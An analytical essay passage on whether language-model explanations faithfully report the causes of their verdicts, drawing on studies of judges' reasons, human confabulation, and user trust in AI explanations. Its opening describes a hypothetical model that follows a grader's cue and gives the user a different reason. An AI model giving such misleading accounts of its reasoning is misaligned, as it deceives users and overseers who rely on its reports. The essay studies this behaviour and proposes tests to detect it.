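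It is easy to see whether a model answered. Observer controls and experiments on activations can help show whether it had access to the cause. Intent is much harder to establish. A model might write in its chain of thought that an automated grader expects answer B, choose B, and then give the user a different reason. The real influence was in its context, so the model was not making up for missing information. The gap Young found between chains of thought and final answers suggests that such cases may be common, but doesn't establish that they are.

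Chacón Sartori applies words such as "grounded" to models whenever their output meets measurable conditions, without claiming that they have inner experiences. The engineer could test sincerity in a similar way, by asking for the explanation again with different instructions, such as a statement that nobody will grade it. If the cue now appears in the explanation, and doesn't appear when it played no part in the verdict, the model probably had the information and left it out the first time. If the cue never appears, and tests on the model's activations suggest that the information was not available to report, "confabulation" fits better. Until someone has run such tests, "unfaithful" is the safer word, because it makes no claim about sincerity.

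### Causes and justifications

Some explanations are valuable even if they don't report what caused the decision. A judge's written opinion gives the losing side something to appeal against, and it may bind courts in later cases. Katz and Zamir note in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* that written reasons are supposed to limit judges' discretion, and that writing them should encourage more careful thought and closer attention to the law. An appeal court can decide whether the law supports a ruling without knowing what went on in the judge's mind.

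Judges' written reasons can omit a factor that affected their decision. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes with an appeal case, varying a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which the judges upheld the original decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other matters of law and policy, but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

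That experiment was small. In a later one, reported in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) had 61 federal judges decide a case about a car accident. They found no evidence that sympathy for one side affected the result, and at best weak evidence that the law did. So it is unclear how often irrelevant sympathies sway judges, but neither experiment gives much reason to assume that the law cited in an opinion decided the case.

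A justification can hide a bias even when it is true. Bortolotti imagines a company director who hires Tim over Arya and cites his confidence and experience, although Arya has just as much of both. Their CVs would show that Tim has no more experience. But suppose Tim does have more experience and Arya has better references. A model picks Tim and gives experience as the most important criterion. An engineer then swaps the names on the CVs and changes nothing else. The model picks Tim again, but now gives references as the most important criterion. Each explanation gives a true and relevant reason and would probably survive an appeal, so only comparing the two verdicts shows that the name decided them.

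A sound but unfaithful justification is enough when a reader can check the reason and the reason settles the matter. If a model rejects a mathematical proof because the fourth line divides by zero, it doesn't matter how the model found the mistake. Such a justification is not enough when reasonable people could defend either verdict, as with Tim and Arya, because a bias can determine the verdict and the model can still give a good reason for it. It is also not enough for predicting the model's next verdict.

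Courts partly deal with this problem by holding judges to earlier rulings. The engineer can do something similar by treating the model's stated reason as a precedent. If experience outweighed references for Tim, it should outweigh them for Arya too.

### The value of confabulated reasons

Bortolotti argues that confabulation can benefit the people who do it. Giving reasons for their choices helps them see themselves as competent and consistent, and people who see themselves this way tend to persist with their goals. She cites research in which graduates who played down how much their preferences had changed were more likely to get desirable job offers. These graduates may have had other advantages too. She also thinks a mistaken reason can start a useful conversation, because other people can challenge it. "I don't know" might end the conversation if they take it to mean there was no reason.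 She accepts that these benefits do not remove the drawbacks, which include further false beliefs, such as the director's belief that Arya is less experienced.

There is no comparable evidence that models benefit from a better self-image. The benefit to conversation could carry over, but only if the engineer checks the model's explanation. If the explanation is that the short reply about bread is more accurate, the engineer may find an error in that reply that the model did not detect.

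Strijbos and de Bruin make a different case, based on what people do after they explain themselves. They imagine a woman who picks a pair of stockings because of its position but believes she chose it for its knit. From then on she buys only stockings with that knit and recommends them to friends. She was wrong about what caused her first choice, but she has made her claim to prefer that knit true by acting on it.

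A model can't carry its stated reason into later verdicts by itself, because nothing of its praise for accuracy remains when the engineer opens a new conversation. The engineer could save the stated reason, add it to every later prompt as a rule, and test the model on new pairs of replies. If the model then picks the more accurate reply whichever order the two appear in, the explanation now describes well how the model judges under that rule, though it is still false about the verdict it was meant to explain.

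Stating a reason repeatedly may not be enough to make someone act on it. Strijbos and de Bruin also describe a parent who always concludes that the children matter more than a promotion, but keeps working late. Eventually the parent's spouse stops listening and wants to see a change in habits. Strijbos and de Bruin suggest using external measures to counter influences that stating reasons may not overcome. If dirty desks make people judge wrongdoing more harshly, as one experiment suggested, courts could require judges to keep their desks clean. The engineer can likewise run every comparison in both orders and accept a verdict only if it is the same both times. This protects the verdict from the effect of order even if the model's explanations never mention order.

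### What explanations do to their readers

Many users will read an explanation without testing it, so its effect on them matters. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) summarises earlier studies of this effect. In one, explanations made people rely more on a model's answers whether those answers were right or wrong. In another, people who saw one explanation at a time trusted unfaithful ones as much as genuine ones. Deceptive explanations can also strengthen people's belief in misinformation, as *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found in tests with news headlines and trivia.

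Palod and colleagues ran their own experiment with difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam. The participants had finished high school but mostly could not solve the problems themselves. Each saw eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for correctly judging which were right. The five groups had about 25 people each. The last column of the table is the share of right answers that people accepted minus the share of wrong answers they accepted, so a higher number means they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

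| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw nothing, and about the same share of wrong ones. They told the two apart as well as people who saw two-sided arguments. Palod and colleagues draw a sharper contrast than these figures support. They conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade without informing, and that only two-sided arguments really helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

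The group shown two-sided arguments accepted wrong answers least often, at a rate 7 points below the group that saw no explanation. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points. Showing both sides is promising but needs a larger trial.

The experiment also tested only whether people could spot wrong answers. Spotting a hidden influence is harder, because a verdict may be reasonable even when the order of the two replies decided it.

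People's sense of having understood the model was also unreliable. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 56.5 percent of the full reasoning texts, which DeepSeek-R1 wrote while working out the answer, and for 83 percent of the one-sided arguments, which a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote after seeing the answer.
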